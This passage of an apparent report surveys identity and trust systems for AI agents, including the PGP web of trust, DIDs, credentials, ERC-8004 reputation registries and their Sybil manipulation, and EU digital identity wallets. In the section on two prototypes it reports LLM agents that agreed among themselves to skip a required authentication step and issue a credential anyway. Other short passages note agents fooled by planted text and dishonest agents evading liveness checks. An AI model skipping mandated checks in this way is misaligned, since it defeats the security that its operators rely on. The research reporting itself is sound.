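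Certificate authorities were useful in the PGP web of trust too. The German publisher Heise ran one that had signed 23,813 keys. Ulrich and colleagues advised newcomers to get a signature from a member of the strong set, and considered the certificate authorities in that set a good choice.

### Why so few people joined

People met at "keysigning parties" to compare documents, then went home to sign keys and rate each other. pgpkeys.eu's *The State of the Keyservers in 2024* names the work of choosing roots of trust, or building a network from nothing, as one of the main reasons OpenPGP struggled to spread.

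PGP version 5 let users delegate some of this with "trust signatures". With a trust signature, a user accepts a colleague's key and also the keys that the colleague vouches for, down to a chosen depth. An employee could trust-sign her company security officer's key once and accept the whole staff's keys. The Linux Foundation tutorial notes that an attacker who steals the officer's key can vouch for anybody, just as with a stolen certificate authority key.

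People also disagreed about what a signature meant. *People vs AI* (iang, 2025), a message to a cryptography mailing list, describes two schools. Americans would sign the key of someone they knew only by a pseudonym, since that was who the person was online. Europeans lined up in two rows and showed each other their passports. The signature didn't record which kind of check the signer had made, and iang blames this for the failure of the whole system. That probably gives one cause too much weight, but the defect was real. The guesthouse owner can't tell whether Ana saw the traveller's passport, watched her set up the agent, or just recognized her email address.

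Signatures also reveal who knows whom. The servers that Ulrich and colleagues studied kept a permanent, dated history, in which they could pick out communities and match them to real social groups. A public signature from a journalist's confidential source could be dangerous.

Withdrawing a key was harder still. Zimmermann's manual admits that PGP has no central list of compromised keys. The owner signs a revocation certificate and has to get it to everyone who might use the key, a task for which the manual wishes her "good luck". An owner who has lost her private key can't sign the certificate at all. (The section on stolen keys discusses recovery.)

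### The 2019 keyserver flooding

The keyservers were supposed to spread both signatures and revocations. They shared data through a system called SKS. Anyone could upload a signature on anyone else's key, and the servers copied it to one another and never deleted it. In the last week of June 2019, unknown attackers uploaded tens of thousands of bogus signatures on the keys of Gillmor and Robert J. Hansen, who maintained GnuPG's list of frequently asked questions. Hansen warned that anyone who imported one of these keys would very likely break their OpenPGP software.

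A reasonable number of signatures on a key is about a thousand or fewer. *OpenPGP flooding attack mitigations* (2019) lists ten flooded keys, including one with 174,612 signatures and Zimmermann's own with 101,023. The extra signatures made real keys unusable because GnuPG handled long lists of signatures very slowly, but they didn't make any false key valid. Gillmor's account, *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, reports about 55,000 signatures on his key, which had grown to 17 MiB. GnuPG usually failed to import the key. Where the key was already installed, checking one piece of code that he had signed took 145 seconds of processor time instead of less than one.

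The attack also interfered with revocation. If GnuPG can't import a new copy of a key, the user won't learn that the owner has withdrawn it. The emergency advice to stop refreshing keys automatically had the same drawback.

Developers had known about the weakness for years. More than a year earlier, somebody had put about 5,000 spam signatures on the key of Werner Koch, GnuPG's lead developer. Gillmor had also drafted a description of keyservers that would resist such abuse. But SKS synchronization relied on all servers filtering data identically, so one operator could not simply start rejecting spam. Nobody could push a fix to the whole keyserver network the way Google pushed one to Chrome in the eMudhra case.

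GnuPG responded in version 2.2.17 by ignoring all signatures from keyservers except those a key's owner makes on their own key. In his note on the change, reproduced in Arch Linux's *Commit in gnupg/trunk (PKGBUILD self-sigs-only.patch)*, Koch concedes that users can no longer get keys for the web of trust from keyservers. Arch Linux undid the change because it broke the project's own chain of authentication.

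### How programs find keys now

Many PGP programs switched to a new server, keys.openpgp.org. It emails the address on a key and publishes the address only if the recipient agrees. It distributes revocations but leaves out other people's signatures by default. The service's own update, titled *three months later*, reports that by September 2019 several programs used it as their default and users had verified more than 70,000 addresses.

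Two other methods avoid keyservers. With Web Key Directory, the owner of an email domain publishes its users' keys on a website. The guesthouse owner would then rely on the traveller's email provider and on the certificate authority that certified the provider's website. With Autocrypt, an email program attaches the sender's key to ordinary messages, so two people who already write to each other don't need to search for keys.

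The synchronizing servers have also survived and now run newer software. pgpkeys.eu's *Keyserver Updates and Roadmap, December 2025* (2025) reports that about half of the public servers running the Hockeypuck program had moved to its latest version. People can still sign each other's keys and send the signatures by email. But a typical user now gets a key from one central server or from a domain's owner, and seldom needs an introducer.

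### The case for reviving it

Easily generated text and cloned voices have given the web of trust new advocates. *LLMs break the internet. Signing everything fixes it*, an essay promoting a protocol called Noosphere, argues that a language model can imitate a person's style but can't produce their signature without their private key. Websites have certificates but most people have nothing comparable, so the essay proposes that people sign whatever they publish and exchange keys with friends, who can then vouch for their own friends.

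A web of trust has advantages for this purpose. It follows relationships that people already have. The PGP data confirm this, since roughly half of the keys connected to any given key in the strong set were also connected to each other, which is typical of a social network. Nobody has to apply for permission to join. There is also no single root to seize, so breaking into one company, as happened at DigiNotar, is not enough to deceive everyone. An attacker has to get past each victim's own introducers.

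The case for the web of trust is stronger against impersonation than against machine-made content, because the owner of a key may well sign an article that a model wrote. One participant in the *People vs AI* discussion suggested that a friend could vouch that someone is a person. Jon Callas, a co-author of the OpenPGP standard, objected that the friend might lie or be mistaken, and asked how someone using a pseudonym would prove it. Even if the friend is right, her signature can't show what the key's owner later does with it, such as handing it to an agent.

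The web of trust also becomes less reliable as chains of signatures grow longer. The essay itself predicts that trust between friends will break down beyond about 150 people. If every signer on a chain is right 95% of the time, a chain of six signatures is right about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). The real figure could be far lower, since the user has never met most of the signers and can only guess how careful they are. The essay proposes using reputation based on a key's past behavior to make up for this, but users would then be judging strangers by their records, without the protection of personal acquaintance.

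A smaller version of the idea is already in use. In February 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a tool for open-source projects overwhelmed by worthless AI-generated code. *Vouch* (Willison, 2026) explains that contributors vouch for newcomers, people without a vouch can't submit code, and a project can "denounce" someone to block them. A vouch is immediately useful, and getting one takes only a comment on the project's page. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* adds that projects can combine their lists into a network. But each project sets its own standard for vouching, so a project that imports another's list may not know what was checked before each vouch, just as PGP users may not know what signers checked.

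In *Trust Without Ceremonies*, Hillebrand proposes dropping the formal step. He argues that PGP failed because it demanded rituals, and that Nostr, a social network protocol in which users sign their posts, can draw trust from ordinary social behaviour instead. This would save effort, but a follow is even weaker evidence than a PGP signature that a name is real, because people follow accounts they find funny or infuriating.

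### When the signers are agents

Software can easily do the chores that wore out PGP's users. *NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) presents a prototype in which one agent signs a statement that another has a certain capability, such as weather forecasting, with a confidence between 0 and 1. Checking each statement takes about 0.017 milliseconds. The statement also specifies what it vouches for, which PGP signatures never did.

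To decide how far to trust a stranger, an agent looks for chains of statements that begin with parties its operator has chosen. A chain with k links is worth 0.5ᵏ times the product of its confidences, so longer chains count for less. The agent then combines the chains as if they were independent:

trust = 1 − (1 − value of chain 1) × (1 − value of chain 2) × …

A chain of two links, each with confidence 0.9, is worth 0.5² × 0.9², or about 0.20. Three such chains together give 1 − 0.80³, or about 0.49. If one company secretly runs the middle agent in each chain, the formula still gives 0.49, although the evidence is worth only 0.20. Gillmor described this problem, and it is worse for agents because they can create new keys effortlessly.

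Larsen and Moghaddam tested this with a ring of 20 fake identities, which reached a trust value of 0.998 when identities were free. They propose charging 1,000 satoshis, or 0.00001 bitcoin, for each identity. If a bitcoin were worth $100,000, the full ring would cost $20, and five identities, enough for a trust value of 0.48, would cost $5. Both amounts are small compared with the $390 ticket a fraudster might want. They accept that the fee deters fake identities but does not exclude them.

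Automation doesn't remove PGP's other problems either. The prototype publishes its statements unencrypted, so anyone can see which agents vouch for which, and competitors might learn who a company's suppliers are. Searching the web of trust can also be slow. One trust calculation took 2.4 seconds in a dense test network of 500 agents. So far the system has run mainly on a private test network.

Honest agents may not be independent witnesses, even if different companies run them. Three agents built on the same model might all be fooled by the same planted text, whereas Ana, Ben and Carla have separate memories and suspicions. It is also unclear what an agent would check before signing, since it doesn't know the traveller from school. If it looks up her domain or government credential, its signature adds little to what the issuer has already attested.

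*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that agents collect signed credentials for particular tasks instead of a single score. For example, a reputable AI consortium would issue a credential for translating legal documents. Such a credential would be clearer than a PGP signature, but the consortium looks a lot like a certificate authority. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) observes more generally that making a reputation system practical often means setting up trusted authorities. It also notes that the "agent cards" many agents now use to advertise their skills are self-reported, and asks who vouches for them.

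The closest thing to a working system is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for public registries on the Ethereum blockchain, where agents have been able to leave feedback about one another since January 2026. Its reputation scores are cheap to manipulate, as the next section describes. *AgentValve* (2026) tries to limit the damage from fake identities without identifying them. Each agent caps how much it will risk on the agents it trusts. If honest agents have extended $400 in total to a cluster of fake identities, creating a thousand more does not raise that total. The drawback is that an agent nobody has dealt with starts with a limit of zero, as the traveller's laptop agent would on its first day.

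## Decentralized identifiers and blockchain registries

On its first day, the agent on the traveller's laptop has no domain and nobody to sign its key, but it can still have a decentralized identifier (DID). The web standards body W3C adopted the DID format in 2022.

### From an identifier to a key

A decentralized identifier (DID) looks like did:web:travel.example. The middle part, "web", names a method, which is a set of rules for finding and changing the record behind the identifier. When an airline gets a message from an agent with a DID, its software uses those rules to retrieve a DID document, a short file that lists public keys and usually an address for reaching the agent. The airline then sends a nonce, the agent signs it, and the airline checks the signature against a key in the document.

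A document can give different keys different powers. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, give each agent an administrative key that can change the document and an operational key that signs everyday messages. The traveller could keep the first key offline and leave only the second on her laptop. Someone who hijacked the agent could then sign orders in its name, but couldn't take the identifier away from her. (The section on stolen keys covers replacing them.)

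### Who controls the record

The method determines who can change, block or remove the document. Under did:web, the document is a file on a website, so whoever controls the domain controls the identifier. The airline again depends on the domain name system and certificate authorities, and a traveller without a domain has to use someone else's.

AgentDID uses a method that records changes to an identifier on Ethereum, a public blockchain. A blockchain is a record that many computers maintain together, so no single one can rewrite it. A program on the blockchain accepts a change only if it is signed with the identifier's own key, so no company can reassign the identifier. Each change requires a fee.

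Some ledgers have a single operator. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built at the Technical University of Berlin that kept its DIDs on a test ledger run by the Province of British Columbia. The two simulated organizations had no part in running or governing the ledger. This was reasonable for a test, but it meant that the provincial government could have shut down the part of the system that was supposed to be decentralized.

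The AT Protocol, which the social network Bluesky runs on, mostly uses a method called did:plc. Its documents are in one directory created by Bluesky's developers. The directory's operator can't forge a change, because each change needs a signature from a key already listed in the record, but the operator could refuse to record a change or stop answering requests. In return for relying on the directory, users can easily switch hosting companies. *Re* (astral100, 2026), a comment to NIST whose main author is an AI agent on the network, reports that more than 40 autonomous agents have identities there and can change hosts without losing their identifiers or posts. It also describes a community scheme in which an agent names its operator and the operator publishes a matching record. Either side can end the link by deleting its record. Requiring both records prevents either side from falsely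 claiming a link to somebody else, but a fraudster who holds both keys can publish both records.

### Credentials and their issuers

A DID gives the airline the agent's public key but no reason to trust the agent. A verifiable credential adds a claim signed by a third party. In AgentDID, the agent sends an issuer a signed request for a credential, and the issuer checks the claim. If the agent claims to have certain tools, the issuer has it use them. If it claims a skill, the issuer runs a benchmark. To check which model the agent uses, the issuer looks for a watermark in its output, a method covered in a later section. The issuer then signs a file containing the claim, the agent's DID and an expiry date, and the agent stores it.

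To present the credential, the agent combines it with the airline's nonce and signs the result. The airline makes several checks:

- the agent's signature matches a key in its DID document, and the nonce is the one the airline just sent;
- the issuer's signature on the credential is valid;
- the credential names the same DID that is presenting it, and has not expired;
- the issuer is on the airline's list of trusted issuers.

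The issuer takes no part in the presentation, so it needn't learn where the traveller flies.

The last check matters most because anyone can create a DID, call it the International Travel Safety Board and issue credentials with valid signatures. A credential's value therefore depends on its issuer's reputation and care. Xu and colleagues prove their scheme secure on the assumption that issuers are honest and that the relying party already has a list of them. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues leave open who should designate trustworthy issuers and under what law, but they suggest adapting the European Union's official lists, which the next section describes.

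Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) object to this dependence in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* because an attacker who compromises an issuer can get it to certify a swapped model. They instead tie an agent's identity to a hash of its model, measurements of its behavior over time, and a human accountable for it. A swap should then show up as changed behavior, whatever the issuer certifies. However, the design doesn't use trusted hardware, so the hash doesn't prove which model is running, and a model altered to misbehave only rarely might pass the behavioral checks. The human's identity comes from existing logins and identifiers, so the airline would still need someone it trusts to confirm who that human is.

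Industry groups are turning credentials into a delegation standard. In March 2026, the identity company Vouched donated a specification called KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a standards group. KYA-OS would express the traveller's permission as a credential with an explicit scope. The foundation's announcement, *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026), describes early demonstrations in which a merchant could verify the agent, the human buyer and the permission, but it gives no test results. KYA-OS has three levels of conformance, and the lowest accepts ordinary login tokens, so a company can adopt it without using DIDs.

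### Two prototypes

The researchers used the Berlin prototype to test whether language models could run these checks themselves. Each of the two organizations had two agents, one of which issued credentials to the other. Software tools handled the cryptography, but the models, from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, chose the next step. For each model, the researchers ran each organization's internal procedure 100 times and the exchange between organizations 10 times.

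GPT-4.1 almost always completed the exchange between organizations and one of the two internal procedures, but often failed at the other, although the instructions were nearly identical. Some agents forgot data they had already received, or waited forever for more. Others misspelled or dropped a field while copying a credential, which broke its signature. These failures are inconvenient but harmless, because the relying party rejects the credential. In one run, a more serious failure occurred when an agent failed to authenticate itself. The two agents agreed that checking one side was enough and proceeded to issue the credential, against their instructions.

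Newer models would probably make fewer copying mistakes, but a security check is weak if the parties can agree to skip it, even if they rarely do. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to move credential routing into ordinary code. The models would still decide when to share a credential and interpret claims written in plain language.

Xu and colleagues measured cost and speed on an Ethereum test network. Registering a DID took about 15 seconds and would have cost an estimated $0.88 on the main network. If the startup gave each of its ten thousand running copies a separate DID, registration would cost about $8,800. Authentication took about 6.5 seconds, mostly spent waiting for blockchain responses. The whole protocol took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents ran it or fifty pairs ran it at once.

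Most of the other half of that time went to checking whether the agent is working properly now, which credentials can't show. The relying party sets a deadline for a small task, such as summarizing a text, looking up the date and computing a hash. It can also ask for a hash of the conversation so far and compare it with its own. These tests catch an agent that has crashed or lost its records. A dishonest agent could pass the first by forwarding the task to a more capable one, and the second by keeping a transcript that its model never reads.

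### The three ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004, the proposed Ethereum standard, is meant to give agents public identities and track records without a central issuer. The Block's *Ethereum to launch standard for AI agent economy on mainnet this week* reported before the launch that the standard had backers at the Ethereum Foundation and the wallet company MetaMask. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an early draft, describes three registries, each a program on the blockchain.

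The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes the agent's services and how to reach it. The number is a token that its owner can sell, and the agent's ratings pass to the buyer because they are attached to the number.

In the reputation registry, clients rate agents. The draft limited scores to a range of 0 to 100 and required the agent's signed permission for each reviewer, which would also have let agents avoid critics. The deployed version has neither rule. Anyone except the agent's owner or authorized operators can post almost any number, with tags to identify what it measures.

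The validation registry records checks of an agent's work. The agent names a validator, which might repeat the job, verify a mathematical proof of the computation or check a report from trusted hardware. The validator then posts a result. Because the agent chooses the validator, the airline still has to decide which validators to trust.

### Empty registrations

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every identity and reputation record on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base up to 13 May 2026. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance launched BSC, and its competitor Coinbase launched Base. The dataset contains 173,473 registered agents across the three blockchains.

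| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents owned by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| Median cost of moving a score to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
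| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The paper's abstract describes the services in the second row as "live", but the analysis counts services declared in the file, so the share that would answer a request may be even lower. More than half of the Ethereum registrations had no link to a file. Most BSC registrations had a valid file, but 49,187 registrations, almost all on BSC, used the same description of a trading agent.

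Ownership figures are hard to interpret. Some large owners are platforms that register agents for other people. For example, one account on Base received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses. Ownership on BSC looks far less concentrated, but one person can open thousands of wallets, and the mass-produced descriptions there suggest that somebody may have done so.

### The price of a good score

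The reputation registry's built-in summary is a plain average. If an agent has *n* ratings with average *m*, an attacker can move the average to any target *t* with one rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. The registry would accept a single rating of about −155,000, which would bring the agent's average down to zero.

Capping ratings at 100 offers limited protection. To raise the average of *n* ratings from *m* to *t*, an attacker then needs *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*) perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 85 would need two to reach 90. On each chain, the median agent needed one, and the only cost was the transaction fee. On Base, agents whose payments the researchers could trace had received a median of $0.70, about 259 times the median cost of manipulating a score.

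The ratings also measure different things. Some reviewers use a scale of 0 to 5, others use 0 to 100, and hundreds of entries on Base record revenue in the rating field. On every chain, at least 98.7% of ratings came without evidence of a payment or a task. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made the type of payment agents there commonly use, so most of the others had probably never bought anything from the agents they rated.

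### Identifying the Sybils

Xiong and colleagues used wallet funding to look for reviewers who might be the same person. A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay fees, so they traced each reviewer's wallet to the address that first funded it, and then to the address that first funded that one. They grouped wallets that led back to a common source, ignoring sources that were programs rather than ordinary wallets.

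This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because two strangers who withdraw money from the same exchange can have the same first funder. Xiong and colleagues don't describe removing exchange wallets or estimate how often their method is wrong. The method also misses attackers who fund each wallet separately. The percentages of flagged reviewers are therefore best read as rough estimates that could be too high or too low.

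The behavior of the largest groups is stronger evidence. On BSC, twenty reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of that chain's total, and most of those ratings gave the same score of 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a program. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 were never active again. Eighty independent customers would be unlikely to behave this way.

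But coordination doesn't always mean fraud. After the researchers removed the flagged ratings, the median score of agents that still had ratings fell by 11 points on Ethereum, as one would expect if the flagged reviewers had been inflating scores. It rose by 9.1 points on BSC and barely changed on Base. Some of the flagged wallets there may belong to automated rating services. Their ratings would still be a poor guide for the airline, because it would be counting one opinion many times.

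### An early deployment

Defenders of ERC-8004 can fairly reply that the study examined it in its first months and judged it by a summary that its designers never recommended. The draft warns that Sybil attacks can inflate the reputation of fake agents, and its designers expect other companies to build scoring systems that filter the reviewers. The validation registry, which is supposed to protect higher-value transactions, was still limited to test networks in April while a working group finished the procedure for hardware attestation, according to Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026).

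Public records may also miss much of what agents do. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David classed about 95% of Ethereum's registered agents as inactive as of 9 June 2026. When a commenter asked whether agents might be dealing with each other outside the blockchain, OB-David replied that high fees on Ethereum probably hid some activity, and noted that Base had many more ratings. Xiong and colleagues' data support the point about Base, but Base also had the largest share of flagged reviewers, and low fees help Sybils as well as honest reviewers.

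Growth hasn't fixed the problem so far. ASPERN, a service that tracks automated finance, listed about 2.36 million registrations and 911,582 ratings on its *rating changes* page around the start of December 2026. Ten addresses had written 34% of the ratings, and 92% of rated agents had exactly one reviewer. On 30 November, ASPERN contacted 2,088 servers that host agents, and 279 responded successfully. ASPERN had reported only 941,317 registrations in October, so part of the increase may come from a change in how it counts. ASPERN also covers more blockchains than the earlier study.

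The proposed *ERC-8126* would add a verification layer on top of ERC-8004. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026) reports that two more drafts entered Ethereum's repository in October. These drafts cover group decisions and links to on-chain records, but they don't address false reviewers.

### Repairs and trusted authorities

Xiong and colleagues recommend fixes for each weakness. Registries should hide agents that fail a standard test of whether they are active. Every tag should have a fixed unit and range. The summary of ratings should use a median or trimmed average, limit each reviewer's influence, and count only ratings tied to a verified payment or task. Changing a score should cost more when more money depends on it. A default filter should group reviewers by their source of funds or by an attested identity, so that the limits apply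 to each person rather than each wallet.

Some of these need only better arithmetic and would help. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) presents a working example called Cairn, which requests evidence with each rating, gives old ratings less weight, and treats scores based on few ratings cautiously. Chard tested it against simulated liars and colluding reviewers. But arithmetic can't make up for nearly free identities. If an agent has four honest ratings, five false ones control the median, and on Base they would cost about 1.4 cents.

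Requiring proof of payment makes fake ratings more expensive, though an attacker can pay their own agent from a second wallet and lose little more than the fees. The requirement is also hard to enforce. Of 669 ratings on Base that cited a payment of the common type, 668 pointed to payments into the same escrow account, which holds money for many agents, so the payment record alone doesn't show which agent earned the money.

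The remaining repairs require someone to make judgments. Someone has to define the tags and decide disputes in which a reviewer may lose a deposit. Someone also has to identify which wallets belong to exchanges, so that the funding filter doesn't treat all of an exchange's customers as one person. If the limits are to apply to people, someone has to attest that two wallets have different owners. This need for judgment is the strongest argument that open registries tend to bring back the authorities they set out to avoid. That has already begun to happen with Helixa, a service that ignores the registry's average and calculates its own score for agents on Base, which users have to trust Helixa to get right.

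A draft Ethereum proposal tries to avoid this with a web of trust for agents, modeled on OpenPGP, which it describes as "proven over 25+ years of deployment". That description seems overstated, given OpenPGP's flooded keyservers and small strong set.

The registries are still useful even though they end up relying on authorities. Several scoring services can compete over the same public data, and the airline can drop one without losing access to the underlying ratings. An authority that attests only that a reviewer is a unique person doesn't have to publish her name. The blockchain also keeps its records available and makes them hard to delete. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only", and a registry would fit that description if everyone relied on the same scoring company.

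### Federated registries

A federated registry relies on authorities by design but divides the work among several of them. The NANDA index, a project that began at MIT, is meant to help agents find each other across registries run by different organizations. According to Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues, each agent has a structured record of its identity and capabilities, called AgentFacts, and uses DIDs and verifiable credentials to support the claims in that record.

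An organization that runs such a registry can refuse a thousand fake agents or remove them later, which nobody can easily do on ERC-8004's open registries. It can also be too lax, like a careless certificate authority, and relying parties would then have to stop accepting its entries. The traveller's laptop agent would need to find a registry that would admit it, and the airline would need a reason to trust that registry.

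## Government digital identity

Most people are already listed in a government register, which gives strangers some reason to trust it. A passport proves a traveller's identity at the airport, and a digital version could do the same for the airline's booking system. The largest current attempt at a digital version is the EU Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app based on a 2024 regulation of the European Parliament and Council. Every member state must offer its citizens and residents at least one wallet.

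### From an identity card to a key

Suppose the traveller lives in Germany. According to the German government's *Frequently asked questions*, the country's wallet will derive her digital identity from her electronic identity card or residence permit. She holds the card against her phone and types its PIN, and the card's chip shows the issuer that the card is genuine. The authorities checked her face and papers earlier, when she applied for the card. The wallet then creates a key pair, and the issuer signs a credential that contains her name, her date of birth and the new public key.

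The private key has to stay out of reach of a thief who copies the phone's data. The European Commission's certification rules mention several kinds of tamper-resistant hardware, including a secure chip inside the phone, a smartcard and an embedded SIM. Another option is a hardware security module in a data centre. France Identité, the French government's identity app, plans to use one for people who enrol with a passport. They won't need a phone with a suitable chip, but they will have to rely on whoever runs the data centre.

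### Revealing one fact

An airline lounge may only need to know that the traveller is over eighteen. If the issuer had signed her details as one block of text, she would have to show all of it, because deleting her name would break the signature. The issuer therefore signs a list of hashes. For each fact it picks a long random number, called a salt, and computes:

hash = H(salt, name of the fact, value)

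To prove her age, the wallet sends the signed list and only the salt and value for "over 18". The lounge recomputes the hash, finds it in the list and verifies the issuer's signature. As with other verifiable credentials, the wallet also signs the lounge's nonce.

Without salts, the lounge could guess hidden facts such as a date of birth. The past 110 years contain only about 40,000 dates, and a computer could hash them all almost instantly and look for a match.

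If the wallet shows the same signed list twice, the list works like a serial number, and a lounge and a hotel could compare records and recognize the same guest without knowing her name. Giving each wallet single-use credentials prevents this, but the issuer could still recognize a credential if the hotel passed it on. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a valid signature exists without revealing it, would prevent that too. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports warnings from digital rights groups that the wallet's safeguards aren't ready and that it could make Europeans easier to track (see the section on governments and dominant companies).

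### Whose signature counts

Governments choose the issuers for the wallet, as browser makers do for the web. The APTITUDE consortium's *Deliverable 2.1 Trust*, from one of the wallet's large pilot projects, describes the procedure. Each member state sends the European Commission data about the providers it has registered, and the Commission publishes separate lists of wallet providers and issuers of identity data. Commission rules also provide for a machine-readable list of certified wallets. An airline in Portugal can look up a German issuer's key and check a traveller's credential without any agreement with Germany.

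A careless issuer would do damage across borders here too, but less than a careless certificate authority such as DigiNotar, which could sign certificates for Google. A compromised issuer in one country could create credentials for fictitious citizens of that country, and services throughout the EU would accept them. But an issuer outside Germany couldn't produce a German identity, provided the airline checks that the country in the credential matches the one on the list.

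The airline has to identify itself as well. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/848* (2025), member states register the relying parties that intend to use the wallet. A registered airline gets an access certificate, which lets the wallet show the traveller who is asking for her data. An agent requesting credentials from other people would therefore need to act for a registered organization.

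### How many countries have a wallet

EU member states have until 24 December 2026 to offer a digital identity wallet. Three of the 27 have one that people can install, or four if Romania's is counted. It is doubtful that any of these apps will have full EU approval by the deadline.

Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in mid-September that three states had delivered wallets and 24 would miss the deadline. An online tracker, *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* (2026), still counted three on 26 October: Denmark, France and Italy. All three were waiting to complete the EU's notification procedure, and Denmark's app could verify age and identity but lacked the wallet's other functions. Another six member states were running public pilots, and 18 were running only closed trials. Romania's status is uncertain. Liang (2026), in *Europe's digital ID wallets move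 from pilots to public rollout*, reported in September that the country had launched its ROWallet, but the tracker's entry, dated August, still described a closed pilot.

On 2 December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) cited a Latvian official who said that practically no country would meet the deadline. The Commission was still developing the certification requirements. This is consistent with the count of three, since people can have an app before it is certified. But an airline in another country has little reason to accept the app until it is certified.

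BMDS's *d-you* (2026), a press release from Germany's digital ministry, announces a launch on 2 January 2027, nine days late, with about 40 partners. Estonia, where people have long used digital identity for everyday business, will take longer. *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, from the country's Information System Authority (RIA), reports that the authority opened an international tender in May 2026 and may need about a year to conclude a contract.

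Security work has also run late. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency expected no security standard for the wallet to be available by the end of 2026. The German government told the Bundestag that the first round of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, was due in June 2026, about six months before launch.

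Many services must accept the wallet, though the traveller can choose whether to use it. According to RIA, public services that require electronic identification must accept it by the end of 2026. Some private companies in fields such as banking, telecommunications and transport must do so a year later. An airline may well be among them.

### Aadhaar

India's Aadhaar system checks identities against a central database. Each person who enrols receives a twelve-digit number, and a government authority stores their photograph, fingerprints and iris scans. In the basic online procedure, a bank sends the authority a customer's number with a fingerprint or a one-time code from the customer's phone, and the authority replies yes or no. More than a billion people have enrolled, a scale the EU wallet hasn't approached.

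Aadhaar's customer needs no smartphone and no private key, since a finger is enough. In return, the authority takes part in every online check and can see which organization asked and when, and an outage at the authority stops the checks everywhere. The EU's design lets the airline verify a credential without contacting the issuer about that traveller. (India also issues signed documents that people can show offline, which work more like the European credential.)

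The two systems also differ in the access an agent would need to act as its owner. An agent can't supply a fingerprint, but if it can read its owner's text messages, it can enter the one-time code, and the bank will receive the same "yes" as if the owner had entered it. A European wallet requires its holder to approve each presentation on her phone, which an agent can't do unless she has given it control of the phone and her PIN.

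### A grant signed by the traveller

Neither system was designed for software agents that make purchases unsupervised. If an owner gives an agent her PIN, it can do anything she can do, including sign a lease. She can instead keep the PIN and sign a grant of authority to the agent.

The European wallet can produce a qualified electronic signature, which has the same legal effect in the EU as one in ink. The traveller uses it to sign a statement that the holder of a certain public key may buy one ticket, for at most $400, before Friday. The agent attaches the statement to its order and signs the order with its own key. The airline then checks three links: the official list vouches for the company that certified the traveller's signature, her signature covers the agent's key, and the agent's key signed the order. (The section on giving keys to AI agents covers the format of such grants.)

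The traveller can appoint a new agent every day, and her government doesn't have to know that it exists. A qualified signature identifies the signer, so the airline gets the name of an adult it can sue, but services that have no use for her name would get it too. The grant also doesn't identify the startup, which the airline would need to reach if the agent ran out of control while the traveller slept.

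### The European Business Wallet

The European Commission proposed an equivalent wallet for companies and public bodies in November 2025, in *Proposition de règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2025), COM(2025) 838. According to a European Parliament summary, businesses would receive official identification data, the Commission would run a directory, and an action taken through the wallet would have the same legal effect as one lawfully taken in person or on paper.

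With such a wallet, the startup could sign a certificate for its booking agent, and the airline could trace that certificate to a company in an official register. The startup could not object that an order was invalid because it was electronic. It might still argue that the agent had no authority to place the order, since treating electronic documents as equivalent to paper doesn't determine who may sign them.

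Businesses and public bodies would hold these wallets. An agent could use one on a company's behalf but would have no legal identity of its own.

### Registering the agent itself

A state could go further and register agents the way it registers cars. The startup would submit its company number and the agent's public key, and the registrar would issue a certificate and record the startup as responsible for the agent. An airline could check the entry before selling the agent a seat, the police could later use it to trace the operator, and the registrar could cancel a dangerous agent's registration. This would work like the license plate that Chan and colleagues described, with the government keeping the register.

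A car, however, remains the same car for years, while the startup may change its agent's software every week. If the state registers the software, it again has to block every copy or none, and if it registers each copy, many entries will be out of date within minutes. It seems more practical for the state to register the startup, and for the startup to certify its own copies and keep records that a court can demand. The Business Wallet would allow roughly this, without a register of agents.

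PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports a widely noticed call for agent identity, made at a conference in August by Doug Cossa, the chief information officer for the US intelligence community. Cossa said that government networks used to give users and devices as little access as possible and now give an agent everything it needs to work independently, but that the agencies share no system for identifying agents. He spoke of a "common identity system", while PYMNTS described the emerging requirement as a digital "birth certificate" for agents. The proposal concerns only agents on the government's own networks, so it is closer to a staff badge than a civil register. Cossa's office planned to begin testing tools in the autumn.

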